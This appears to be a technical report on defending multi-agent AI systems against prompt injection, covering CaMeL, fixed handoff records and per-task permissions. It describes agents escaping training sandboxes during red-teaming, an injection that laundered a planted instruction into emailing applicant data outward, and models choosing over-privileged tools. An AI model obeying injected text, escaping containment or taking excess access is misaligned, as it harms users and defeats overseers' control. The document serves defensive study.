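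A cutoff is also hard to maintain. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's models escaped its offline environment through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI then paused training until 1 October. It still has to connect the environment to some services for measurements, logs and identity checks. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI set its own agents to attack the training environment, and they found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. Some agents also escaped from their virtual machines. OpenAI says none found an easy route to the internet that its monitors would have missed. It has fixed flaws in its own systems and contributed fixes to public projects, including gVisor, which Anthropic uses for its chat service.

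These results come from some of the most capable models available, using an enormous amount of computing power to try to escape. An ordinary research agent in a well-configured sandbox is much less likely to get out. The more pressing problem is what such an agent does with the access its owner has granted.

Neither company appears to have restored live access. In late October, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* still listed Anthropic's cutoff among the industry's recent security measures. OpenAI has said it will wait until better safeguards justify broader access, but it hasn't said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

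## How can research findings reach the agent that holds the code without carrying an attack?

A planted web page that misleads the research agent can also mislead the coding agent if the coding agent reads the research agent's report. Suppose an attacker publishes a fake advisory that says projects must add a package called lib-compat when they upgrade. If the research agent copies this into its report and the coding agent adds the package, the attacker has changed the company's source code without reaching the machine that holds it.

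Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, carried out an attack of this kind. In their system, one agent could query a database, another could send emails and Slack messages, and an orchestrator passed work between them. They asked it to send a summary of all the job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The orchestrator included the planted instruction in its request to the messaging agent, which had no access to the database but sent the data to both Julie and the outside address.

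Each of the three agents had its own defence against prompt injection, and each defence worked as designed. The attack succeeded because text that one agent treated as untrusted reached another as an instruction from its supervisor. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

A coding agent without internet access can still be attacked through the research findings it receives. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) warns that outside documentation could make a coding assistant write insecure code, import a malicious package or leak private data in a commit. Even if the assistant only names the package in the code and never downloads it, a developer may install it when the build fails.

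### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed keeping untrusted text away from the model that can use tools. This privileged model takes the user's request, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. An ordinary program called the controller sits between them, storing text under names such as VAR1 and showing the privileged model only the names.

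If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system takes these steps:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the controller puts the summary on the user's screen.

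A hostile email can corrupt the summary, but it can't inject instructions into the privileged model, because that model never receives the email or the summary. Willison makes an exception when the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison calls his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model defeats the design. Users can also defeat it by pasting in hostile text.

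In the running example, the privileged model could put VAR2 in the company's package list without knowing that it stands for version 4.4. But it couldn't adapt the company's code to a release note it isn't allowed to read.

### Deciding the actions in advance

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, including Willison's. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Agents restricted in this way can't do arbitrary tasks. The table applies the patterns to the vulnerable library.

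| Pattern | How it works | Possible use | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | A model picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | Choosing whether to release or restore a version | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | A model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Fetching a named advisory and filing a report | Change what one step passes to the next |
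| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer; a program or another model combines the answers | Asking of each advisory whether it concerns the library | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | One model acts, while another reads untrusted text | Inserting a version number that the acting model can't see | Supply a wrong value |
| Code-then-execute | A model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Running the whole upgrade as a fixed program | Supply a wrong value |
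| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has produced a query or action | Dropping an employee's pasted text after making a search query from it | Affect the query itself |

Plan-then-execute is the easiest of these to add to an ordinary agent. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) divides the work between a planner that lists the steps and an executor that carries them out. In one of its examples, the plan is to find a company report on the web, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. A hostile website can't add a step to this plan, but it can turn the email into a phishing message.

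Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the executor only the tool that the current step needs. While it calculates a total, for instance, it shouldn't be able to send email. They also describe systems that make a new plan when the first one fails. Replanning weakens the protection if the planner first reads the tools' raw output, because hostile text can then influence the new plan.

A fixed plan works poorly for research, because one advisory may lead to another that nobody knew about when the plan was made. Since the research agent holds no secrets, the company can let it choose which page to read next, and use stricter patterns where its findings reach the coding agent.

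### Tracking where each value came from

The dual-model pattern prevents hostile text from changing which actions are taken, but the text can still change the values used in those actions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recounts an example from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model looks up the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, it may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model sends the document there while still following its plan.

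CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to prevent this. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, the program would read the notes, have a quarantined model extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Because the address came from the untrusted notes, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.

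The record consists of tags called capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor to CaMeL, says the tags list a value's sources and who may read it. Hardy's capabilities, by contrast, authorised their holder to use a file. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which might allow an email to a known address and require the user's approval for any other.

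Somebody has to write and maintain those policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says relying on users to think about them makes him deeply nervous. He still considers CaMeL the first credible defence against prompt injection that doesn't just add more AI.

CaMeL protects a single agent, and all three agents in the job-applicant attack were using it. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore built multi-CaMeL, which splits every request between agents into a message and a set of variables. In the running example, the message might be "upgrade the library to the version supplied", with 4.4 as a variable. Only the message reaches the receiving agent's planning model. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output and keeps the tags on variables passed between agents.

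### Does CaMeL work?

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides each task's tools among several agents. The table gives the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
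| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. Two older models account for almost all of the improvement in the average, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. CaMeL may still be useful for newer models, because the attacks didn't adapt to their target, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger ones might have succeeded against GPT-5.5. They also ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so the test doesn't measure how well it protects values such as Bob's address.

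*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on the original AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29.9% of ordinary tasks and 31.0% of tasks under attack. The paper's own rival system completed about 61% and 57%, though the comparison required adapting CaMeL's code. In the study by Peters-Gill and colleagues, five undefended models averaged 71.0% on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, but their scores ranged from 22.7% to 88.7%, so the choice of model could account for much of the apparent gap between them and CaMeL.

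Running the same models with and without CaMeL gives a better estimate of how much it hurts performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues did this on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one further point for those two. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler defences.

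Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to write its program before it saw any data. If a tool returned something unexpected, the agent couldn't add a step. In some tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the agent above it continued without noticing.

This restriction would probably limit a coding agent more than most agents, because debugging consists largely of reading an error and deciding what to do next. The company could use CaMeL's separation for the handoff and let the coding agent work normally afterwards, as long as nothing from the handoff enters its context as free text.

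### What fixed plans still let through

An attacker who can't add a step to a plan may still be able to choose between the steps already in it. Suppose the company's plan is to install the fixed version if one exists, and otherwise switch off the feature that uses the library. A fake page saying that no fix exists would take the feature offline. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering.

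One design for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen uses a planner that never sees the screen, so its plan has to cover whatever might appear there. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks.

Many of the plans included a step for closing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as one. The agent could click it and land on the attacker's website while following its plan exactly. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or asking a second model, can catch some of these tricks, but neither is certain to work. A company should therefore make sure that every branch of a plan is acceptable, including those it never expects to use.

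Branches can also leak information. Suppose a plan sends an outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an injected instruction could make that answer depend on a private note. The outsider would then learn something about the note, although neither number came from it. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this gap by also tagging values according to the branch that produced them, but the study doesn't test it.

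*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) reports a subtler leak in CaMeL's tracking. A program might set a variable to 0 and change it to 1 only if a private note contains a certain word. If the program makes the change, CaMeL tags the variable as private. If it doesn't, the variable stays at 0 with no tag, even though the 0 reveals that the word is absent. Multi-CaMeL is built on the same interpreter and has the same flaw.

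These attacks are considerably less dangerous than ordinary prompt injection because none of them gives an outsider free control of the agent. They matter most when an attacker can guess the plan, which is easier for a routine job such as upgrading a library.

### Changing one agent's access partway through

Another approach is to use one agent and change its access during the job. *Escaping the Trifecta* (Duffield, 2026) describes an agent that starts work whenever someone escalates a bug ticket. It can search the web freely in its research phase, but loses web search before it can query production data. To search again, it needs a person to review its context and approve.

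Duffield points out that the ticket itself may contain private data, which the person escalating it should remove. The source code is private too. A company can withhold the code until the second phase, or decide that the code is much less sensitive than production data and allow it in both phases.

Meta's Rule of Two permits a similar one-way switch. An agent can start with untrusted input and outside communication (A and C), then gain access to internal systems (B) once outside communication is disabled. Meta does not detail how to do this safely.

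The main difficulty is that turning off web search doesn't erase what the agent has already read, so a hostile page may still be in its context when the production data arrives. The agent then has properties A and B, and the company's safety depends on removing C completely. Turning off search removes only part of C. Duffield's agent typically finishes by opening a pull request, so if the repository is public, a hijacked agent could publish production data there.

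The table lists things that could survive the switch and what to do about them. The entries are engineering judgements.

| What could survive | The danger | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the agent's context | It can influence work on private data | Start a new session, or block all outside communication and changes |
| Downloaded files | They may contain instructions or code that runs later | Discard the machine and start a clean one |
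| Memory, settings and shared caches | They can carry hostile text or files into a later job | Make them read-only during research |
| Running programs | They may keep a connection that they opened earlier | Stop them before granting new access |
| Other routes out | Data can leave through email, package downloads, links or images | Block them outside the model, and remove links and images from the answer |

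Keeping the context can work for an agent that only answers an employee's questions about private data, if it can't contact outsiders or change anything. A coding agent should start with a fresh context instead, because its job is to change code and a hostile page in the old context could influence those changes. Codex's setup phase is safer in this respect because internet access normally ends before the agent starts.

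Going back to research is riskier than leaving it, because the agent's context now contains private data. Duffield's human reviewer might have to find one customer's details in a long record of the agent's work. A short question written for a new research session would be easier to check, though the reviewer could still miss something in it.

### A fixed record for the vulnerable library

The safest handoff in the running example is a record with three fields: the package, the version that fixes the flaw, and the advisory number. An ordinary program checks each field against a package registry and an advisory database that the company trusts. Suppose the company is running version 4.2. The handoff could work like this:

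1. The program asks the research agent for a fix to a named package.
2. The research agent returns its record.
3. The program rejects the record unless it has exactly three fields, each in the right format. A version, for example, may contain only numbers and dots.
4. The program checks that the package is the one it asked about, that the advisory exists and names that package, and that the version is in the registry. The version must also be newer than 4.2 and appear in the advisory as fixed.
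5. The program fills in a fixed instruction, "upgrade this package to this version", using the registry's copy of each value, and gives it to the coding agent.

The program should ignore the descriptions in the registry and the database, because outsiders may have written them. "Trusted" here means only that the company relies on these sources to find out which versions exist and which flaws each version fixes. Packages in the registry may still be harmful.

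This would have stopped the lib-compat attack, because the record has no field for an extra package. The fourth step rejects a package with a name similar to the real one. It also rejects a fake advisory's claim that version 4.3 fixes the flaw if the database lists 4.4.

The record also has very little room for a hidden message. If 50 versions of the library existed and the program accepted any of them, the choice would convey at most log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits. If only three passed all the checks, it would convey about 1.6 bits. Neither is enough to encode a new instruction for the coding agent.

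A harmful record can still pass every check. If three versions fix the flaw, a hostile page could persuade the research agent to choose the one that is slowest or most likely to break the company's service. It could also persuade the agent to report that there is no fix, which would leave the vulnerable version in place. An attacker who has taken over the maintainers' account could publish a malicious release and get it listed as the fix. The record would then be accurate, but the company would install the attacker's code. The handoff can't prevent this, so the company still needs to test new releases and review them before they enter its internal mirror.

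The record leaves out a lot that the coding agent could use. Release notes may list a renamed function, a removed option, or the need to back up data before upgrading. Users on a forum may report that the new version fails on a particular operating system. The coding agent can discover the renamed function when the build fails, but it may not learn that a backup was needed until after the data is lost.

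Some of this detail can safely go back in. The program could add a yes-or-no field for whether the upgrade changes stored data, and require a person to review the upgrade if the answer is yes. It could also compare the old and new packages and list the changed functions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest something similar for a software engineering agent. A quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted description of the available functions, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive this if the format is strict enough. Thirty characters can still hold a short order, such as delete_all_tests_before_build, so it's also worth checking that each function exists in the package.

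For everything else, the research agent can write a full report for a person to read. That person shouldn't paste paragraphs from it into the coding agent's prompt, because free text can carry an attack.

The more thoroughly the program can check a record, the less useful the research agent is. If the advisory database already lists the fixed versions, a program could read them there without a language model. The agent is most useful for what the database can't confirm, such as which of three versions causes the fewest problems, but false answers are also hardest to catch there. The company should probably use the program for routine fixes and save the research agent for difficult ones, with a person reading its report.

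The coding agent's questions to the research agent need limits too, since they could carry source code to the open internet. A fixed form, with fields for the names of a public library and one of its functions, would let the coding agent ask for help without quoting the company's code.

### Misplaced trust and poisoned memory

The fixed record works only if text has no easier way to get from one agent to the other. Anthropic warns that a system may trust a sub-agent's output more than an ordinary tool result because it came from "us", but the sub-agent may only be repeating what a stranger wrote.

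A filter that ranks text by its author could make this worse. If the research agent files its report as an issue on the company's GitHub project from a team account, GitHub's integrity filter would rank the report with the team's own writing, well above a stranger's issue. The coding agent might then read a stranger's words contained in the report. A safer rule is to give any report the trust level of its least trusted source. Peters-Gill and colleagues make the more general point that information shouldn't become more trusted just because it has passed from one agent to another.

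Memory can carry hostile text from one session to the next. Anthropic's examples are a product's saved memory, the instruction files Claude Code loads, shared work folders, and the files scheduled agents use to track their work. If an injection gets into any of them, the agent reads it again every time it starts. Discarding the agent after each task doesn't help if its replacement loads the same files.

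Anthropic expects checking this material with a classifier at the start of each session to become more common. A simpler precaution is to prevent the research agent from writing to anything the coding agent loads. If the research agent needs its own notes, such as a list of useful websites, the company can keep them separate and clear them regularly.

### Permissions that are dangerous in combination

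Checking each agent's permissions separately can miss what the agents could do together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives an example with two agents. The first writes evidence for a review. The second reads it and decides whether to release a restricted item, which the first agent can then use. Each permission looks reasonable on its own, but together they let the first agent influence the decision that gives it access.

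The running example has the same weakness. The coding agent has no production credentials, but it writes the software and some of the tests that the deployment agent relies on. If a hostile README causes it to weaken a test, the deployment agent may release a faulty version without breaking any of its own rules.

Parisel proposes finding such combinations by mapping which agents can influence others. One agent may influence another if it can write to something the other reads. If two agents can communicate directly, Parisel assumes influence runs both ways, because even an agent that only receives tasks can send back a misleading answer. The map includes only connections between parts of the company that are sufficiently distant or sensitive.

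To measure that span, Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and so on. The distance between two permissions on different resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering are both part of operations, one level below the top, so D = 1. With F = 1.75, the distance between a sensitive resource in each is 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.22. Two equally sensitive resources within one finance team have D = 3 and a distance of about 0.014. The example sets the threshold at about 0.22, so the map includes the first connection but not the second.

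An agent's effective autonomy then includes whatever it can do itself and whatever can be done by the agents it can influence, directly or through other agents. If both handoffs in the running example exceed the threshold, the research agent's effective autonomy includes releasing software to the live service, even though it holds no credentials for that service.

Parisel's "least autonomy" requires that no agent's effective autonomy span too great a distance, that the company have approved every connection on the map, and that no two agents form a dangerous combination such as the one in the review example.

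The theory is deliberately pessimistic. It is based on whether two agents can communicate, not on what they can say, so a checked three-field record counts the same as a free conversation. It may therefore flag many connections that are safe in practice. The results also depend on how the company draws its tree and sets the threshold, and Parisel illustrates the method on an invented company without testing it on a real one.

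The map still helps find connections that need attention. In the running example, it points to the link between the coding agent and the deployment agent. The company could keep release tests that the coding agent can't edit, run them on a separate machine, and have a person review any change to them.

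## Can permissions be worked out automatically for each task?

The research, coding and deployment agents in the running example have fixed roles, so on most tasks they have some access they don't use. If the company has 30 code repositories and the coding agent's role includes them all, the agent can change 29 unrelated ones while it replaces the vulnerable library. The alternative is a task-scoped permission, which a program grants for one task and withdraws when the task ends.

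Researchers have tried predicting the right permissions from the wording of a request, finding them by experiment, and granting them as the work proceeds.

### How finely access can be divided

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call with seven pieces of information: the people and agents who passed the request along, the operation, its target, its arguments, the delegated access, the session, and evidence of where the request came from. A company can set limits on any of these. The examples in the table are illustrative.

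| What the company limits | Example for the coding agent | What the agent could do without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | It sees no tool for merging changes | Merge its own work |
| Permitted calls | It may open a pull request only after the tests have run | Submit untested changes |
| Arguments | The pull request must go to one named repository | Change any repository its access covers |
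| Data returned | A search of other projects' code returns at most 20 lines | Copy those projects in full |
| Passing access on | It can't delegate its permissions to another agent | Let a less restricted agent act for it |
| Duration | Access ends when the pull request is open | Reuse the access in a later task |

Hiding a tool blocks its safe uses as well as its dangerous ones. The coding agent has to open pull requests, so it is more useful to limit which repository it can open them in.

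### Do models choose the least powerful tool themselves?

Surplus tools matter more if models don't reliably choose the narrowest tool that would do the job, and there is evidence that they don't. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) found that 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of 544 scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues cite this finding in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*.

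Each scenario offers six simulated tools, three ordinary and three more powerful, and any one of them can complete the task. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the test on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They give the example of changing an employee's manager. The ordinary tools go through the personnel system and its checks, while one of the powerful tools writes directly to the employee database.

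The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, and a second call works. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors caused many of these choices. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 it switched to one after a single ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 it switched after two had failed.

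The "6 of 11" figure is not very stable. In the rerun, two of the six models fell well below 30%: DeepSeek-v3.2, from 31.8% to 18.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B, from 55.9% to 12.9%. The count also excludes a lot of unnecessary escalation, because it leaves out cases where a model tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Kimi K2.5 had a rate of 18.0% in the rerun but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

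The rerun also tested whether it helps to tell the model how powerful each tool is, by adding a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to every tool description. Labels alone mostly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. Combining them with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool worked better. For Qwen3.5-397B, the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. This is a large improvement for very little work, but almost half the scenarios were still either unfinished or finished with more power than necessary.

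A cautious agent can also fail to finish its task. Without labels or the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of scenarios, but it completed the task in only 19.9%. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably teach it to choose narrow tools. When Yang and colleagues tried such training on Qwen2.5-7B, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of choosing over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, which is still too high for a company to rely on the model to avoid a dangerous tool.

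### Predicting permissions from the request

Noyan tested a system that sets permissions before the agent starts. The system grants a permission only if the department's role allows it, a classifier predicts that the task requires it, and it doesn't form a forbidden combination with another permission. For example, a task that can read the database may not also make web requests, unless it belongs to the data and analytics department, whose work sometimes requires both.

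The test used 600 requests at an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. Each permission was worth one to three points according to its risk, for a total of 31. Compared with granting every permission, the department limits alone removed 27.9% of the points, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. An average of 4.85 points per request remained, and about 0.5 of those points came from permissions the task didn't need.

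The 84.4% looks better than it is because the measure counts every removal as a success, including mistakes. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. The combined system denied at least one necessary permission in 23% of the test tasks. Before the experiment, Noyan had set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could have a wrongful denial, and at least 90% of the permissions granted had to be ones the tasks needed (a precision of 0.90). No version met both conditions.

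Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, denied a necessary permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 21% and 23% for the small classifier at the same settings. A company that cares more about leaks would prefer the small classifier, and one that cares more about interruptions would prefer Haiku.

No agent carried out these tasks, so the study has no success rate. The closest figure is the 77% of tasks that received every permission they required. Some of the other 23% might have succeeded without the missing permissions.

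The rules forbidding certain pairs of permissions made no difference in the main test, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Without the classifier, the rules reduced the access of three departments by 11.5–13.6% but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the pair, but the rules removed one because the department's role included both. Noyan suggests blocking an agent from using one permission in a pair only after it has used the other, but hasn't tested this.

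The result for department limits is only weak evidence against fixed roles, because a department such as engineering does many kinds of work, while the research agent in the running example does one.

### Removing tools to see what breaks

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, find narrower roles by experiment. Their system removes a tool, runs the task again in a sandbox and checks whether it still succeeds. A tool's necessity is

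necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

In one example, an agent with 47 tools had to find a failed release in the logs and file a bug report. Removing the tool that reads cloud files cut the success rate from 93% to 5%, and removing the tool that creates bug reports cut it to 8%. Removing the command shell made no clear difference, even though the agent had used it in 31% of its runs with full access. Without the shell, the agent read a copy of the logs with the file tool. A company that based permissions on past use would have kept the shell, which is among the most dangerous tools an agent can have.

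A set of 47 tools has about 140 trillion possible subsets, too many to test. PRISM therefore runs 512 experiments on each set of test tasks and trains a model to predict whether a task would succeed with any selection of tools. PRISM then groups similar tasks into roles, about seven on average, and chooses tools for each role.

For each new task, a router picks a role using only the task's description. If its confidence is low, the router grants only the tools that the two most likely roles share and prompts the user about the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

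PRISM also accounts for connections between tools. If one tool's output can serve as another's input, an attacker who controls the first may be able to influence the second. Luo and colleagues define blast radius as the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker could reach through such connections from the worst starting point. When they left out the step that minimises blast radius, the success rate barely changed, but the blast radius rose from 15.9% to 27.3%. Two roles with the same number of tools can therefore pose quite different risks.

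They tested PRISM on 325 tasks with 160 tools and compared it with several other systems, including Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy while the agent works. The last row of the table comes from a separate test with 486 prompt injections.

| | Full access | Progent | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available, on average | 45.7 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| Reduction in tools | 0% | 69.4% | 78.3% |
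| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| Blast radius | 100% | 33.8% | 15.9% |
| Injections that led to a high-risk action | 58.2% | 20.5% | 6.1% |

The 1.2-point loss in completed tasks is small enough to be chance. The lead over Progent may be overstated, because Luo and colleagues wrote Progent's policies themselves and its developers might have written better ones. The four models tested date from 2024, and newer models might manage with fewer tools or find more harmful uses for the ones they keep.

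PRISM's results support well-chosen fixed roles more than separate permissions for every task. Its roles stay the same across tasks, and only the choice of role depends on the request. Luo and colleagues rejected a separate tool set for each task because so many sets would be hard to review and reuse. In the running example, the company could write its three roles by hand and use similar experiments to find tools that an agent doesn't need.

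### Granting access as the work proceeds

A single task can need different access at different times. Progent can narrow its policy automatically during a task but needs approval to widen it. AgenTRIM, another runtime system, limits which tools are available to the agent at each step.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a system that hides a risky tool until the task needs it and the system has recorded authorisation for it. Every tool has a written contract that states what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is. An ordinary program searches for the best chain of tools from the current state to the goal, and shows the agent only the next tool or tools in the chain. For example, an agent answering an email sees the search tool first, then the reading tool, then the drafting tool. The sending tool appears only after a trusted step has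 confirmed the recipient.

The program chooses the chain with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool counts 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4, and λ represents how strongly the company wants to avoid risk. Suppose a goal can be reached in one high-risk step or three low-risk ones. With λ = 0.25, the short route scores 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2 and the long one scores 3. The program picks the lower-scoring short route, but the high-risk tool isn't authorised, so the task gets stuck. With λ = 2, the short route scores 9, so the program picks the long one.

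This setting had a large effect in the experiment, which covered 182 tasks and 100 simulated tools. With λ = 0.5, the system wrongly blocked half of the tasks that required an authorised risky action, and overall success fell to 89%. With λ = 2, every task succeeded. The system showed the agent an average of 0.18 medium- or high-risk tools per step, compared with 26 when all tools were visible.

The agent in that test was a simple program that obeyed an injection whenever it could see the tool the injection asked for. Injections succeeded every time with all tools visible and never with the gate at λ = 2. Iyer and Babu then tried seven commercial and open models. A filter that ignored risk let through 25% of the injections for every model, and the gate let through none. The identical 25% suggests that we can learn little about the models from this test. The filter shows a model only the next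 tool or tools, and the researchers forced the models to pick one where the service allowed it, so a model had little chance to refuse.

The gate is only as reliable as the record of authorisation. If the text of an email can mark its own sender as a confirmed recipient, an attacker can open the gate, and Iyer and Babu report that the defence collapses in that case. The gate also doesn't check what the agent does with a tool after authorisation. In the running example, the release command could stay hidden until the test machine has recorded, in a file that no agent can edit, that version 4.4 passed.

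Parkinson and colleagues propose a more gradual method, which charges the agent for extra access from a limited budget. Reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is

cost per minute = total power of the extra permissions ÷ (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two that the session would have. An agent with untrusted input that wants to read and write a public repository would have two of the three, so it pays (1 + 3) ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 12 units a minute. The system refuses any request that would add the third property, whatever the budget. It also remembers properties after the access ends, because text the agent has read stays in its context.

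In their illustrative simulation, an agent that requested read and write access for 20 minutes used 240 units of its budget to repair a broken build. An agent that read the code first, requested write access later and gave it up after six minutes used 93. Nobody has yet tested whether real models would limit their access like this. The rerun of the 544 scenarios suggests that showing models how much of the budget each permission uses changes their behaviour somewhat, but that the company would still have to enforce the budget.

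### Unclear, manipulated and honest requests

A request often doesn't contain enough information to determine its permissions. An employee who writes "Replace the vulnerable library" may not know whether the new version will require a change to stored data, and a larger classifier can't recover a fact that isn't in the request. Permissions with vague boundaries are also a problem. In Noyan's test, permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the remaining unnecessary risk, partly because it covered both harmless and sensitive records. Noyan thinks splitting such permissions would now help more than improving the classifier.

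An attacker can also gain more access by manipulating the task description. If the company worked out the coding agent's permissions from the research agent's written report, a hostile web page could cause the report to say that the upgrade requires the production database. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much access when it reads a poisoned description, but all 600 requests in the test were honest, so the study didn't measure how often this would happen. The employee's original request, or the checked fields that pass between the agents, is a safer basis for permissions.

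Fixed roles are still useful because they limit what a fooled classifier can grant. Noyan's department limits removed only 0.2 percentage points more than the classifier did by itself, but that was on honest requests with the classifier working. Even if an attacker uses a clever description to persuade the classifier to approve everything, a coding agent whose role excludes production credentials can't obtain them.

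Denials that block legitimate work can also weaken security. At Noyan's rate of 23%, a company that assigns 200 tasks a week would have to reconsider permissions for about 46 of them. If it asks staff to approve the missing access, they may start approving almost everything, as Claude Code's users did, which would give the agents broad access again. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that when an agent keeps needing the same extra permission, the agent's owner should consider adding it to the role. This reduces repeated requests, but a series of reasonable additions can gradually make the role too broad.

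A denial may also lead an agent to try something worse, as Claude did with the property map. The 544 scenarios can't show how often this happens, because their tools returned temporary errors rather than refusals.

### What simulated tools leave out

All these methods would work less cleanly on live systems than in simulation. In the 544 scenarios, every ordinary tool had been checked to make sure it could complete its task. On a live system, the narrow tool might be inadequate, and the agent would then be right to ask for a more powerful one. The agent would find it harder to tell a brief fault from a real limitation, and researchers would find it harder to score its choice.

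PRISM needs an environment it can reset after every experiment. A company can't repeatedly send real payments or delete customers' records to find out which tools matter, so it would have to build a realistic copy of its systems. Luo and colleagues warn that simulated tools return a narrower range of results than live ones, which may make their success predictions too optimistic. Even in simulation, the predictions were right only 81.4% of the time for small selections of tools like those PRISM chooses. New kinds of task would probably reduce success further until the company updated the roles.

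Simulated tools also have only the effects listed in their descriptions. A live file editor might change a script that another program later runs, and two jobs might share a cache, as Cline's did. In 200 checks of PRISM's map of connections between tools, Luo and colleagues found seven missing connections, all involving credentials that the agent had passed on in ordinary language. Iyer and Babu assume that an agent can't call a hidden tool by any route, which a company would have to verify on its own system.

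Real systems can't always withdraw an agent's access instantly, as a simulation can. GitHub, for example, can issue an app a token that works only for named repositories and expires after an hour. Ending access sooner requires a proxy or a check each time the agent uses the token, and a request already under way may still finish.

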